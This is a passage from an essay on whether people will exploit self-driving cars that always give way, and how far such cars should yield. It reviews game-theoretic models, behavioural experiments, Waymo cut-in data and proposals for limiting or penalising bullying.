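### Would this be a loss?

Millard-Ball thinks pedestrian priority could be good. Parents might let their children play in residential streets, and cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane without fear of the cars behind. He also sees a chance for planners to design streets around pedestrians.

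This would partly restore how city streets worked before cars arrived, when, according to Maclean's, people used them for trade, play and conversation. Cars and trucks killed 7,000 American children in 1925 alone. After a long public argument, cities gave the roads to cars and built playgrounds to keep children off them. Today's custom of waiting for cars grew out of that danger, so it isn't obviously worth preserving once the danger has gone.

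People who step out at a pedestrian crossing may only be claiming a right the law already gives them. This is exploitation in the game-theoretic sense, but there is nothing wrong with it. Someone who steps out between parked vans, away from a crossing, has a weaker case.

When someone makes a car give way instead of waiting, the overall effect on the street depends on the traffic. Suppose he saves 10 seconds and a lone car loses 8. Together they are slightly better off. If five more cars are queuing behind the first, the six lose about 48 seconds between them, and a bus full of passengers would make the loss much larger. He has no reason to take this into account, because the delay falls on other people.

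### Drivers who cut in

Drivers can exploit a cautious car too. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) warns that drivers who understand a car's crash-avoidance system may "game" it by cutting in front of the car, knowing it will slow down or swerve. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) raise the same worry about both human drivers and pedestrians.

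A driver needs less assurance than a pedestrian because his car protects him. If the worst he expects is a dented wing, *C* might be 50 instead of 1,000, and he will push in if he thinks the chance of a collision is below about 2%. The same goes for a driver who refuses to yield at a junction or on a narrow street.

Each cut-in delays the self-driving car only slightly. In the earlier example of a safe following distance, a car doing 45 mph kept 29 metres from the vehicle in front. If another driver pulls in 8 metres ahead, the car has to drop back another 21 metres, which adds about a second to its journey. The greater concern is safety, because the car has less room to stop until the gap has reopened.

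In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) found that drivers in Waymo's recordings cut in with a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of Waymo's car and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars. This fits the prediction, but drivers might also leave smaller gaps because they have noticed how reliably the car brakes.

Self-driving cars might even exploit one another. Millard-Ball points out that most forecasts assume they will cooperate, although each could save its own passengers time by cutting in front of another that is sure to brake. If one company made its cars slightly pushier than its rivals', its customers would arrive sooner, and the rivals would have a reason to do the same.

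### The driver who comes head-on

Jenkins (2016), in *The “good enough” ethical setting for self-driving cars*, considers a driver who plays chicken by driving on the wrong side of the road straight at a self-driving car. He asks whether the car should endanger its own passengers to avoid a crash that the other driver is causing.

Suppose that if the car stays in its lane and brakes, its passengers face an expected harm of 10 and the reckless driver faces 50. If it swerves off the road, he faces none and its passengers face 20. Harm minimisation favours swerving, because the total expected harm is 20 instead of 60. The reckless driver has then shifted all the danger onto the passengers, who did nothing wrong, and doubled their expected harm.

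Jenkins suggests that the car may need to give less weight to harm that falls on people who are breaking the law. In this example, the car would stay in its lane if it counted harm to the driver at less than a fifth of its full value. But engineers would have to predict how badly each person would be hurt, and somebody would have to decide how much to discount harm to each lawbreaker. Jenkins notes that slightly exceeding the speed limit should not count the same as playing chicken.

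The adjustment also helps only when the passengers are safer if the car stays in its lane. If a head-on crash would expose them to an expected harm of 50, and swerving to only 10, the car should swerve even if the other driver's life is given no weight. A completely selfish car would also swerve, so making the car less altruistic wouldn't stop this kind of exploitation, because anyone who values their own life can be forced off the road by someone who seems not to value theirs.

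A car designed to put its passengers first would be harder for pedestrians to exploit, because hitting a pedestrian is much less dangerous to the people inside than hitting another vehicle. But Millard-Ball argues that manufacturers will still err on the side of caution, because they face huge liability if their cars hit people.

### The helmet problem

A policy on unavoidable crashes can also change how people behave before any crash. Lin imagines a self-driving car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, one wearing a helmet and one not. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm should hit him. But this punishes him for being careful, and Lin fears that some riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid being targeted.

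Lin sees the same problem with cars. If a self-driving car is programmed to favour hitting vehicles that protect their occupants well, it will target brands known for safety, such as Volvo. Some customers might then buy less safe cars. The car could instead be programmed to hit the rider without a helmet because he has been reckless, but Lin replies that this would be a judgement about justice, which goes beyond reducing harm.

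The effect on helmet sales would probably be tiny. Suppose a rider's yearly risk of dying is 1 in 2,000 without a helmet and 1 in 3,000 with one. The helmet cuts his risk by 1 in 6,000 a year. He would be better off without it only if self-driving cars choosing to hit helmeted riders added more risk than that. Such a choice requires an unavoidable crash, two possible victims and enough control to pick between them, so it should almost never arise. Robohub's *Letting policymakers handle the trolley problem* objects that engineers would have to teach the car to recognise helmets just to deal with an extremely rare case.

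This answers the worry about incentives but not the worry about fairness. The careful rider still has a complaint if the car hits him because he is wearing a helmet, just as the woman in Lawlor's Follow the Leader case does if it hits her because five people copied her.

A more common version of the problem arises whenever a car gives extra room to people who seem vulnerable or unpredictable. A good car slows down for a child who is not looking, so an adult can make it slow down by pretending not to look. Millard-Ball observes that this gives pedestrians an incentive to act unpredictably. Unlike taking off a helmet, staring at a phone near the kerb requires no sacrifice, and it works at every crossing. The car often cannot distinguish pretence from real distraction, and if it stops slowing for people who seem distracted, it will hit some who really are.

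### Leaving the care to the machine

Economists would call this moral hazard, or taking less care because somebody else will bear or reduce the risk. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models the problem as a set of linked games. Human drivers respond to one another, the manufacturer chooses a design based on how it expects them to respond, and the lawmaker chooses liability rules based on how it expects everyone to respond. In the paper's simulations, human drivers could become less careful if they thought the roads had become safer.

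The order in which people act matters too. In the parked-vans scene, the man steps out first and the car responds. Shavell (1983), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, showed that whoever acts first takes the other's response into account. He found that both sides take the right amount of care under a liability rule that leads the second party to act well if, and only if, the first has done so. A car that brakes equally hard for careful and careless people does not meet that condition, so his result does not guarantee that people will stay careful around it.

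However, taking less care does not always leave pedestrians worse off. Suppose a pedestrian rates the effort of looking before crossing as a harm of 0.05 and a collision, as before, as a harm of 1,000. Among human drivers, looking cuts his risk of a collision from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. This reduces his expected harm by 0.9, so he looks. Among self-driving cars, looking might cut his risk from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000. This reduces his expected harm by only about 0.02, which is less than the effort of looking, so he stops.

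He has become careless, but his risk is now 1 in 50,000, a fifth of what it was when he was careful among human drivers. If a machine can watch the road with less effort than he can, it makes some sense to let it. His carelessness becomes a problem when it delays or endangers other people, or when he takes his new habits to a street full of human drivers. Thompson and Read say their simulations of mixed traffic show how differences in behaviour between the two kinds of car could cause more crashes during the transition.

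### What the pedestrian has to know

The argument assumes that people can tell which cars drive themselves. This is easy with today's robotaxis, which have conspicuous sensors and often an empty driver's seat. If self-driving cars looked like all the others, a pedestrian could judge only the average risk across all cars. Suppose again that one human driver in 200 would fail to stop and that self-driving cars practically always stop. The average risk falls below one in a thousand only when about four-fifths of the cars drive themselves. Until then, the risk of meeting a human driver who fails to stop would deter pedestrians from exploiting the self-driving cars.

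If people can recognise cars that always give way, they could benefit from exploiting them as soon as the first one arrives. But this works only when there is no human driver in the next lane, and on most streets there still is one.

People also need some idea of the car's policy, which they can learn by watching the car. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes driving experiments in which people passed an autonomous car more often after repeated encounters with it. But what they learn about one company's cars may be wrong for another's. The Conversation mentions reports that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was running with some of its safety systems turned off, which pedestrians could not have known.

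Finally, people who want to exploit the car must trust its brakes, and a rational person would struggle to gain that trust from experience alone. To be 95% confident that a car fails less than once in a thousand times, he would have to see it stop about 3,000 times without a failure. Few people will do that, so most will rely on published crash records, what friends tell them, or a hunch. Some will be too cautious and others too bold. In Soni and Fox's experiment, participants who forced emergency stops said they would have been less aggressive without the human operator there to stop the vehicle.

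These conditions don't have to apply to everyone. A few confident people can hold up traffic, and others may copy them once they see it works.

### Stopping distance

Even perfect software can't stop a car instantly. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 15.5 metres to stop from 30 mph. Even a car that always tries to give way can guarantee to stop only for people who leave it that much room, so a sensible pedestrian still has to judge its speed and distance.

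A pedestrian who steps out in front of the car may misjudge how much room it needs to stop. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 25 metres. If he has learned on dry days that 16 metres is enough, he would be hit at about 19 mph the first time he stepped out at that distance in the rain.

Driving more slowly reduces this danger but, as with the parked vans, makes the car easier to exploit. At 15 mph on a dry road, the same car stops in less than 5 metres.

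## Do people in fact take advantage of cautious machines?

People can exploit a self-driving car only if they know it will stop and are willing to take advantage of that. Game theory assumes this willingness, but people often let strangers go first when they could push in, partly because they would feel bad otherwise. They might show a machine the same courtesy or much less.

### Games against a computer player

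*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this willingness in nine online experiments with small sums of money, 2 cents a point in most of the games. Each participant played a game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI that cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

In the Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players chose at once. They got 70 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 100. In the game of chicken, the players got 70 points each if both gave way and nothing if neither did. If only one gave way, that player got 20 and the other got 100.

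| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | – | – | 43% | 22% |

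Like a pedestrian who sees that a car has already stopped for him, the second player in the Trust game knows that the other side has cooperated and risks nothing by taking advantage. Three-quarters of second players cooperated in return when the first player was a human, but only a third did when it was an AI. They had expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, so distrust of machines does not explain the difference.

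A wish to beat the machine does not explain it either. In the Stag Hunt, both players got 100 points if they cooperated, while a player who refused got 50 whatever the other did. Refusing when the other cooperated put a player ahead but earned him 50 points less than cooperating would have. People cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a human, and the small difference could be chance.

Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to see how people repay kindness. The second player, either a human or an AI, could take a risk to benefit the first player, with nothing extra to gain. The first player then chose whether to split $2 equally or keep it all. People shared about half as often with the AI as with a human, and those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty when the other player was an AI.

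Chicken, the game closest to an encounter on the road, gives some of the weakest evidence of exploitation. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction they had predicted. With two-sided tests, the results for chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma would fall just short of statistical significance. When they repeated two of the games with 636 more people and different descriptions of the AI, exploitation remained strong in the Trust game but weakened in chicken. They attributed this partly to people being more cautious during the COVID-19 pandemic.

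A "crash" in this game was also very mild. Someone who refused to give way gained 30 points if the other player yielded and lost 20 if not, so refusing gained points on average if the chance of a crash was below 60%. For the pedestrian in the earlier example, the limit was about one in a thousand.

The AI's losses also didn't hurt anyone in particular. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and many still exploited it in the Trust game. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently if a particular person stood to lose. Their experiment is therefore closer to an encounter with an empty robotaxi than with one carrying someone who is late for work.

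The games probably predict small discourtesies better than they predict whether people will step out in front of a car. A driver who refuses to let a robotaxi out of a side road risks nothing and saves a second or two. Ophelia Deroy, the senior author, gives this example in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*. She warns that if nobody lets self-driving cars join the traffic, they will cause jams at the side of the road.

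### Japan and the United States

The difference in guilt may depend on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan who played the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma with the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the earlier experiments.

In Japan, 66% of second players in the Trust game repaid a human's trust and 56% repaid the AI's, a much smaller gap than among the Americans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese players cooperated about as often with the AI (42%) as with humans (41%). On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

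Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation as absent in Japan, which somewhat overstates their results. When they combined the two games, 69% of the relevant Japanese players cooperated with a human and 61% with the AI. That gap could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest tendency to exploit machines. There is better evidence that Japanese players exploited the AI less than Americans did, although most of it comes from the Trust game. If drivers differ in the same way, they might take advantage of a cautious robotaxi less often in Tokyo than in Los Angeles. However, none of the Japanese participants played chicken, and guilt over a few cents may not be much like guilt over making a car wait.

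### Drivers whose cars prevent the crash

Removing the danger of a crash can also change how people treat one another. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. Two cars drove towards each other on a single-lane track for ten rounds, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly. Either driver could leave the track to let the other past, but this cut their speed by 75%. By taking turns, they could share the lost earnings.

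When the drivers had no assistance and no way to communicate, one gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds, and they crashed in 10.7%. With automatic braking, one driver gave way in 48.6% of rounds. Automatic steering swerved both cars off the track just before a head-on crash. With it, one driver gave way in only 4.7% of rounds, and nearly everyone drove straight ahead and waited for the machine to swerve.

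Some pairs could also send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you". Among pairs driving without assistance, the messages raised the share of rounds in which they took turns from 5.3% to 24.7%. Pairs with automatic steering never took turns, with or without messages.

Without automatic steering, a driver who refused to give way risked crashing and earning nothing. With it, he lost no more time by driving straight ahead than by swerving himself, so he had no selfish reason to give way. The theory of exploitation predicts the same of someone who meets a car that always swerves. But both drivers here were people with the same assistance, so neither was exploiting a machine. When messages were available, drivers with automatic steering also earned more than those without assistance, about 65 cents a round compared with 56.

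Automatic braking had the opposite effect, so a machine that helps prevent crashes doesn't necessarily make people selfish. Shirado and colleagues think the braking gave drivers time to work out who should go first but left the decision to them.

People also seemed to keep driving selfishly after the automatic steering was turned off. Fifteen pairs drove five rounds with it and then five without it, and they did not give way significantly more often in the second five. The sample was small and the experiment was short, but if the effect is real, people who get used to cautious cars could become less considerate towards human drivers too.

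A follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), compared physical robot cars with virtual ones, using 240 people in 120 pairs. The physical cars led people to communicate more and return favours more often, so experiments on a screen may make people look less considerate than they are on a real street. In the experiment, however, automatic steering outweighed the benefit of physical cars.

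### Pedestrians in virtual reality

Virtual reality can recreate some of the fear of crossing in front of a car without the danger. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, had 36 people in headsets each deliver pizzas across a busy virtual street 30 times. Participants could wait until all the traffic had passed or walk into a gap of about three seconds in front of an approaching car. The researchers told them that self-driving cars would always stop and that human drivers might not.

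The researchers estimated that pedestrians had, on average, a 73% chance of crossing early in front of a self-driving car and a 26% chance in front of a human-driven car. This result is the clearest experimental support for the prediction that pedestrians will step out when they know a car will stop.

Participants could also signal to the human drivers, who stopped for them half the time. When Şahin and colleagues compared self-driving cars with human drivers who would stop when signalled, the chances of crossing early were almost equal, at 71% and 72%. They conclude that the risk of a crash matters to people much more than whether a machine is driving. This comparison is weaker than the main result because it selects trials partly by what participants chose to do, leaving out those in which they walked out in front of a human driver without signalling.

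The conclusion seems to conflict with the money games, where people treated the AI worse even though it was no more cooperative than a human. Both results could be right. People can act on their feelings about the other player when they risk only a few cents. When a car is coming, they may be so afraid of being hit that guilt makes little difference.

Other people also affected participants' choices. The chance of crossing early was 38% when participants were alone and 16% when a police officer was watching, although the officer caught them only half the time and the only penalty was losing the points for that delivery. A mother and child waiting at the kerb made no difference. When another pedestrian stepped out, the chance rose to 74%, but he also stopped the traffic, so participants could follow him safely.

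The participants were young, with an average age of 25, and they rated the virtual street as not very realistic. They were also playing for points, and being hit in the game was far less serious than being hit by a real car, so the 73% figure is probably too high for a real street.

In *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) tested a virtual car that did not always give way. It used the Sequential Chicken model and could slow from 30 to 15 km/h, but it never stopped. In the first experiment, 11 people crossed ahead of it in only 6 of 55 encounters. In the second, nine people did so in 12 of 130. In the third, six people met a smaller vehicle on a park path. It could slow to 4 km/h, and they crossed ahead of it in 30 of 88 encounters.

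The same research group had earlier asked people to play Sequential Chicken as a board game and by walking towards each other. Those players cared more about saving time than about avoiding a collision. In virtual reality, participants considered a collision so much worse than losing time that the researchers could not set an upper limit on the difference.

Camara and colleagues did not tell participants that the car was automated, and the participants had no particular reason to hurry. The experiments therefore show that people hold back from a vehicle that may not stop, but do not test whether they would exploit one that always stops. The samples are also tiny, and some people took part in more than one experiment.

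People may behave unrealistically even in front of a real vehicle. In Soni and Fox's experiment, 27 pedestrians each made 20 crossings in front of one. It hit nobody but had to make three emergency stops. In the version of Sequential Chicken that best matched the pedestrians' choices, a crash was only as bad as losing about 3 seconds. Nobody would agree to be run over to save 3 seconds, so the participants were probably relying on the human operator to stop the vehicle, as those who forced the emergency stops suggested.

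### What people say they would do

*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an online survey by Zhao and colleagues, in which 493 Australians reported a stronger intention to cross in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers in risky situations. They also trusted the self-driving cars more and thought crossing in front of them was less risky. In a video-based survey of 589 people in China, Feng and colleagues found that people who trusted self-driving cars more were more willing to cross.

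Some drivers said they planned to drive aggressively around self-driving cars because they assumed the cars would have to stop, according to an early study of attitudes described in Business Insider's *Aggressive drivers are going to bully self-driving cars* (2016). Wang, Xiao and Liang observe that research on such bullying has mostly described what drivers do, with little on the psychology behind it.

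These answers show that many people understand the incentive. They are poor evidence of how often people will act on it, because respondents risk nothing by sounding bold in a questionnaire. Most of them had also probably never encountered a self-driving car, so they were imagining how they would treat one.

### What drivers do around Waymo's cars

Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers and found that the gaps were about 2 metres shorter for Waymo's cars. The difference remained when they compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at similar speeds.

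The most dangerous cut-ins were rarer, however. Only 9.1% of drivers left less than 5 metres in front of a Waymo car, compared with 14.4% in front of a human driver. If drivers were simply relying on Waymo's brakes, we might expect more of these very short gaps.

Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car were also typically travelling 6.9 km/h faster than it was. The researchers take this to mean that drivers expected the car to make room. But a faster car pulls away from the one behind it, and at that difference in speed the gap would grow by the missing 2 metres in about a second. In 91% of cases, the Waymo car was not closing on the other car when that car cut in. Many of these drivers may simply have been overtaking a slower vehicle.

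Waymo's cars also keep a larger distance from the vehicle ahead, which gives other drivers more space to move into. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether drivers are responding to this extra space or deliberately exploiting the car, since the recordings do not show what drivers intended. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that people follow self-driving cars more closely than they follow human drivers. A following driver gains little from the readiness of the car ahead to give way, so drivers may feel safer around these cars.

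The recordings come from a collection that researchers first described in 2021, when far fewer drivers had experience with robotaxis. They therefore provide little evidence about drivers who now meet these cars every day.

### Pedestrians and driverless minibuses

Camara and colleagues describe the clearest street evidence about pedestrians, which comes from trials of automated minibuses in European cities. The minibuses stopped whenever anyone stepped in front of them. After a few days, some pedestrians appeared to have learned this and began stepping out on purpose. This happened about once every three hours.

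Pedestrians can therefore discover a machine's caution without a researcher telling them about it. But the figure does not show what share of pedestrians did this. If a minibus met 50 people an hour, one person in 150 stepped out on purpose. People may also be bolder with a slow minibus than with a car doing 30 mph.

One deliberate interruption every three hours is also far too rare to cause gridlock. At the 8 seconds per stop estimated earlier for a car doing 20 mph, it would take up less than a tenth of one per cent of the vehicle's time. But the most pessimistic forecasts are about crowded city centres full of self-driving cars, and we cannot tell from a few minibuses what would happen there.

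### Harassment, protest and vandalism

Some people interfere with self-driving cars for reasons other than saving time. Şahin and colleagues cite news reports of incidents ranging from rude gestures to someone pointing a gun at a car. They write that some companies responded by testing unmarked cars. They also describe an experiment in which people believed a car was driverless. Some were playfully curious, others were aggressive, and some stepped in front of it on purpose.

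Only some of this is exploitation. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car to catch a train uses its caution to save time. Someone who stands in front of a robotaxi to protest against it or film its reaction also relies on it not to run him over, but he wants to stop the car. Someone who slashes its tyres may not depend on its caution at all.

Counting all these incidents together would exaggerate how often people exploit the cars for gain and hide the danger to passengers. If two men stand in front of a robotaxi at night and threaten the woman inside, a human driver might reverse or edge past them, while a very cautious car could leave her trapped. News reports show that people do make such threats, but not how often, partly because journalists rarely report uneventful trips.

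### What happens as people get used to the cars

Several of the studies suggest that people become bolder with experience. In Camara and colleagues' first experiment, the few people who crossed ahead of the car mostly did so after the first trials, once they had seen how it drove. The pedestrians around the minibuses took a few days to become bolder.

Drivers adapt too. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, some people learned to ignore a simulated self-driving car's attempts to slow them down and came to pass it more often. Others, using a driving simulator, learned to anticipate the car's moves and avoid them. The paper acknowledges that some of this may be practice, since people could have become better at driving in the simulation.

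One large experiment seems to show the opposite. In this virtual-reality study of 180 people, pedestrians waited longer before crossing when some or all of the cars were self-driving. Şahin and colleagues suggest that those pedestrians were unsure what the cars would do, whereas participants in their own study knew from the start that the cars would always stop. If so, early caution around robotaxis may be a poor guide to how people will behave after living with them for years.

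Some bad behaviour may fade with time, however. People who step in front of a car just to see what it does will probably lose interest, but someone who saves ten seconds every morning by doing so has a reason to continue. Companies have also begun to make the cars more assertive, so what people have learned about them may soon be out of date.

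## How far should the car go in giving way?

When a company makes its cars more assertive, it limits how much they give way to other people. Such a limit can be fair, but only if it does not affect emergency braking. If someone is in the car's path, the car must do its best to stop, even if that person stepped out on purpose and has done so many times before.

The limit on giving way applies to smaller things. A car might keep going rather than stop for a man standing on the kerb with no right of way, or let a fourth driver in a row out of a side road. It might also avoid putting its passengers at some risk, for example by driving close to a wall, so that someone can keep walking down the middle of the road. In each case the other person has to wait or move over, as he would with most human drivers.

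Refusing a favour is very different from threatening harm. In theory, a company could end most exploitation by programming its cars not to stop for about one pedestrian in a thousand, because that risk would deter someone who only wants to save a few seconds. If its fleet met 300,000 pedestrians a day, and 1% of them still stepped out because they were small children, were confused or had misjudged the distance, the cars would hit three people a day by design. Most of those people would not have been trying to exploit the cars, and no saving in time could justify the harm.

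### The case for a limit

A human driver who stops to let somebody cross is deciding about one person, but *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* points out that the designers of self-driving cars have to settle such trade-offs systematically for every vehicle. People then learn the policy and adjust to it, so a company should judge it by what they do once they know about it. The 18 specialists interviewed for the paper consistently put safety first and were more willing to compromise on efficiency and comfort.

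A change in people's habits could affect safety as well as delay. Suppose people in a district step out in front of traffic 10,000 times a year. Human drivers who hit one in 1,000 of them would cause 10 injuries, and self-driving cars that hit one in 10,000 would cause one. If people came to rely on the cars and stepped out 200,000 times a year, there would be 20 injuries, even though the cars were as careful as before. If people stepped out only 50,000 times, there would be five injuries, still half as many as with human drivers. Whether the cars reduce injuries therefore depends on how much people's habits change.

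Giving way also delays other people. A driver who waits ten seconds for a stranger gives up his own time, whereas a robotaxi company gives up the time of its passengers and of everyone behind them. In the earlier example, six cars lost 48 seconds between them so that one man could save 10. Nobody asked the people in the queue, and one of them may have been taking a child to hospital. The passengers perhaps have a weaker claim than a pedestrian, because they chose to travel by car and so helped to create the danger and the traffic. That is a reason for them to accept more of the delay, but not all of it.

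Letting someone without right of way go first is usually a favour. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. A woman who drives a colleague to work every day may stop doing so even if he has come to count on it, and she has more reason to stop if he has started to keep her waiting. But she should tell him beforehand, and she can't make him get out halfway down the motorway. Similarly, a company may withdraw a courtesy that people take for granted, but it should warn the public first, and its cars must never withdraw the courtesy from somebody already crossing in front of them.

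### Objections

Some people think pedestrians should come first. Cars create the danger and take up most of the street, so on this view a pedestrian who makes a car wait is only taking the priority he should already have. This is a good argument for changing the law to give pedestrians priority on more streets. The limit on giving way would not affect that priority, because it applies only to people without the right of way. The argument is less convincing as a case for letting each pedestrian decide for himself when to make traffic wait, since he may be holding up a full bus. It is also weaker on a main road than in a residential street, where residents might reasonably want cars to wait for nearly everyone.

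A more serious objection is that many people who step out are not trying to take advantage of the car. A small child, a man with dementia and a tourist looking the wrong way may all move just like someone who is. Software cannot detect motives, so the limit should not depend on them. Like Lawlor's rule about safe spaces, it can depend on things the car can detect, such as where a person is, whether they have priority there and whether they have begun to move.

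Mistakes then do little harm. If the car drives past a confused man on the kerb, he waits a few more seconds, and if he steps out, it brakes for him as it would for anybody. The car has to be going slowly enough to stop in time, so the limit on giving way must not change how it approaches places where people like him are likely to be.

An adult might stare at his phone near the kerb just to make the car slow down. The car should still slow down, because he may really be distracted, but it need not stop. Dropping from 20 to 12 mph for 30 metres adds a little over 2 seconds to the trip, compared with about 8 for a full stop. Some people will get away with pretending to be distracted, but most passengers could accept a delay that short.

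Companies could abuse a limit on how far their cars must give way. A robotaxi earns more when its trips take less time, so its owner has a reason to treat anyone who slows it down as exploiting its caution. A public authority should therefore decide when a car doesn't have to give way, or at least review the companies' rules.

### Making bullying unprofitable

Besides refusing favours, a car could penalise people who take advantage of it. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried this on drivers who take the car's right of way, which the researchers call bullying.

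The idea comes from the theory of repeated games, in which players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. A car's threat has to be safe to carry out, and it should cost the car no more than necessary. A Stackelberg leader is a player who commits to a policy first, after which the other player responds in whatever way suits him best. A Stackelberg punishment is the policy that is best for the leader among those that keep the other player's payoff at or below a cap, θ. If π is the car's policy and *M*(π) is the driver's best response to it, the car chooses π to

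maximise *A*(π, *M*(π)), subject to *D*(π, *M*(π)) ≤ θ,

where *A* is the car's expected payoff and *D* is the driver's.

To find this policy, the algorithm treats the encounter as a tree of alternating moves and works backwards from the ends. At each position, it records the pairs of payoffs the two sides could still reach. Where the car moves, it can take any branch or choose between two at random, so the possible pairs include every point on the line between the two branches' payoff pairs. Where the driver moves, the algorithm keeps only the outcomes he would accept if the car made his alternatives as bad as possible. At the start of the tree, it picks the pair that is best for the car without giving the driver more than θ.

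Cooper and colleagues tested the policy in an online game with American participants. A human-driven car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

For 18 participants, the car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if they drove onto it out of turn. For the other 37, it did the same until a participant bullied it. In the next round, it took the bridge first and crept across, which delayed the participant by about 18 seconds and cut their pay to 2 cents. If the participant behaved, the car then went back to cooperating. It also sounded its horn when bullied and throughout each punishment, because without the horn people had not understood why it was blocking them.

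About 15% of each group never bullied the car. Of the rest, all 16 who met the cautious car bullied it more than once, compared with 17 of the 31 who met the punishing one. Afterwards, 73% of the group with the punishing car called their own driving fair, compared with 32% of the other group. One participant justified taking advantage of the cautious car by calling it "completely submissive". The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the delay and the horn, but participants' comments suggest that the delay mattered more.

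The punishment was probably harsher than necessary. In the simplified game the researchers used to compute the policy, the driver earned about 12 cents for crossing first and about 10 for crossing second, so bullying gained him 2 cents, or 4 seconds. The punishment then took away 8 to 10 cents. With a cap of 8 cents, bullying would still have been a losing choice on average, and the car would have had to block the bridge for only about 6 seconds.

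The method is much harder to use on real streets. In the game, nobody was waiting behind the players, but a robotaxi that slows to a crawl to punish one driver also delays its own passengers and everyone behind it. It also rarely meets the same driver twice in a row. A fleet could recognise a driver's number plate, but it might then punish someone else who had borrowed the car. A human who deliberately held up traffic to teach another driver a lesson would also hardly count as careful and competent.

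In a gentler version, the car takes its turn whenever it has the right of way and can safely go. A driver who is only testing whether the car will yield then gains nothing, but this policy does not stop a driver who enters the bridge anyway.

### Small penalties for pedestrians

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, look for penalties that would make pedestrians yield. In their Sequential Chicken model, people yield because there is a small chance of a collision, but Camara and Fox reject this penalty as unethical. They also warn that if someone died, the law might treat the programmers' decision as premeditation, and so the death as murder.

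But mild penalties can also deter people if they are frequent enough. If a pedestrian gains 1 by stepping out, a penalty of 2 deters him as long as it follows more than half the time.

A short delay could serve as such a penalty. Camara and Fox mention several others that people have discussed, including sounding the horn and spraying jets of water. They explore a different one, in which the car comes uncomfortably close to the pedestrian but can still stop.

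To work out how close that is, they divide the road in front of the car into zones. In the nearest zone, the car can no longer stop in time. In the farthest, the pedestrian has time to get clear by himself. Between them is what Camara and Fox call the trust zone, where the pedestrian cannot get clear but the car can still stop, so his safety depends on the car. If the car's speed is *v*, its reaction time *t* and its braking rate *r*, the trust zone begins at a distance of

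*vt* + *v*²/2*r*

and ends at

*v*(*T* + *w*/*u*),

where *T* is the pedestrian's reaction time, *u* is his walking speed and *w* is the width of the car.

A car doing 5 mph that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in about 0.8 metres. A pedestrian who takes half a second to react and walks at 1.4 metres per second can get clear of a car 1.8 metres wide only if it is at least 4 metres away. If the car creeps to within 2 metres of him, it can still stop easily, but he will probably feel uneasy. Camara and Fox found that, for a vehicle moving at walking pace, the zones bounded by such stopping and escape distances closely match the distances that the anthropologist Edward Hall measured between people interacting with one another.

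But this unease affects pedestrians whatever their motives. An approaching car frightens a child or an old man with a walking frame at least as much as it frightens a commuter who has learned that it always stops. Someone who panics may step back into the path of a cyclist. Edging towards such people to hurry them up does not show the consideration that the British draft principles ask for.

A company could try to direct the penalty at the right people, but Camara and Fox see legal problems with that too. A car that kept records of individual pedestrians would need their consent under European data protection law, and one that guessed from age or clothing might break equality law. They add that engineers have almost no precedent for deliberately harming the public, even slightly. A brief use of the horn seems acceptable when someone stands in front of a car to block it, since human drivers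 do the same, but driving at people is not acceptable.

### Weighing other people's interests

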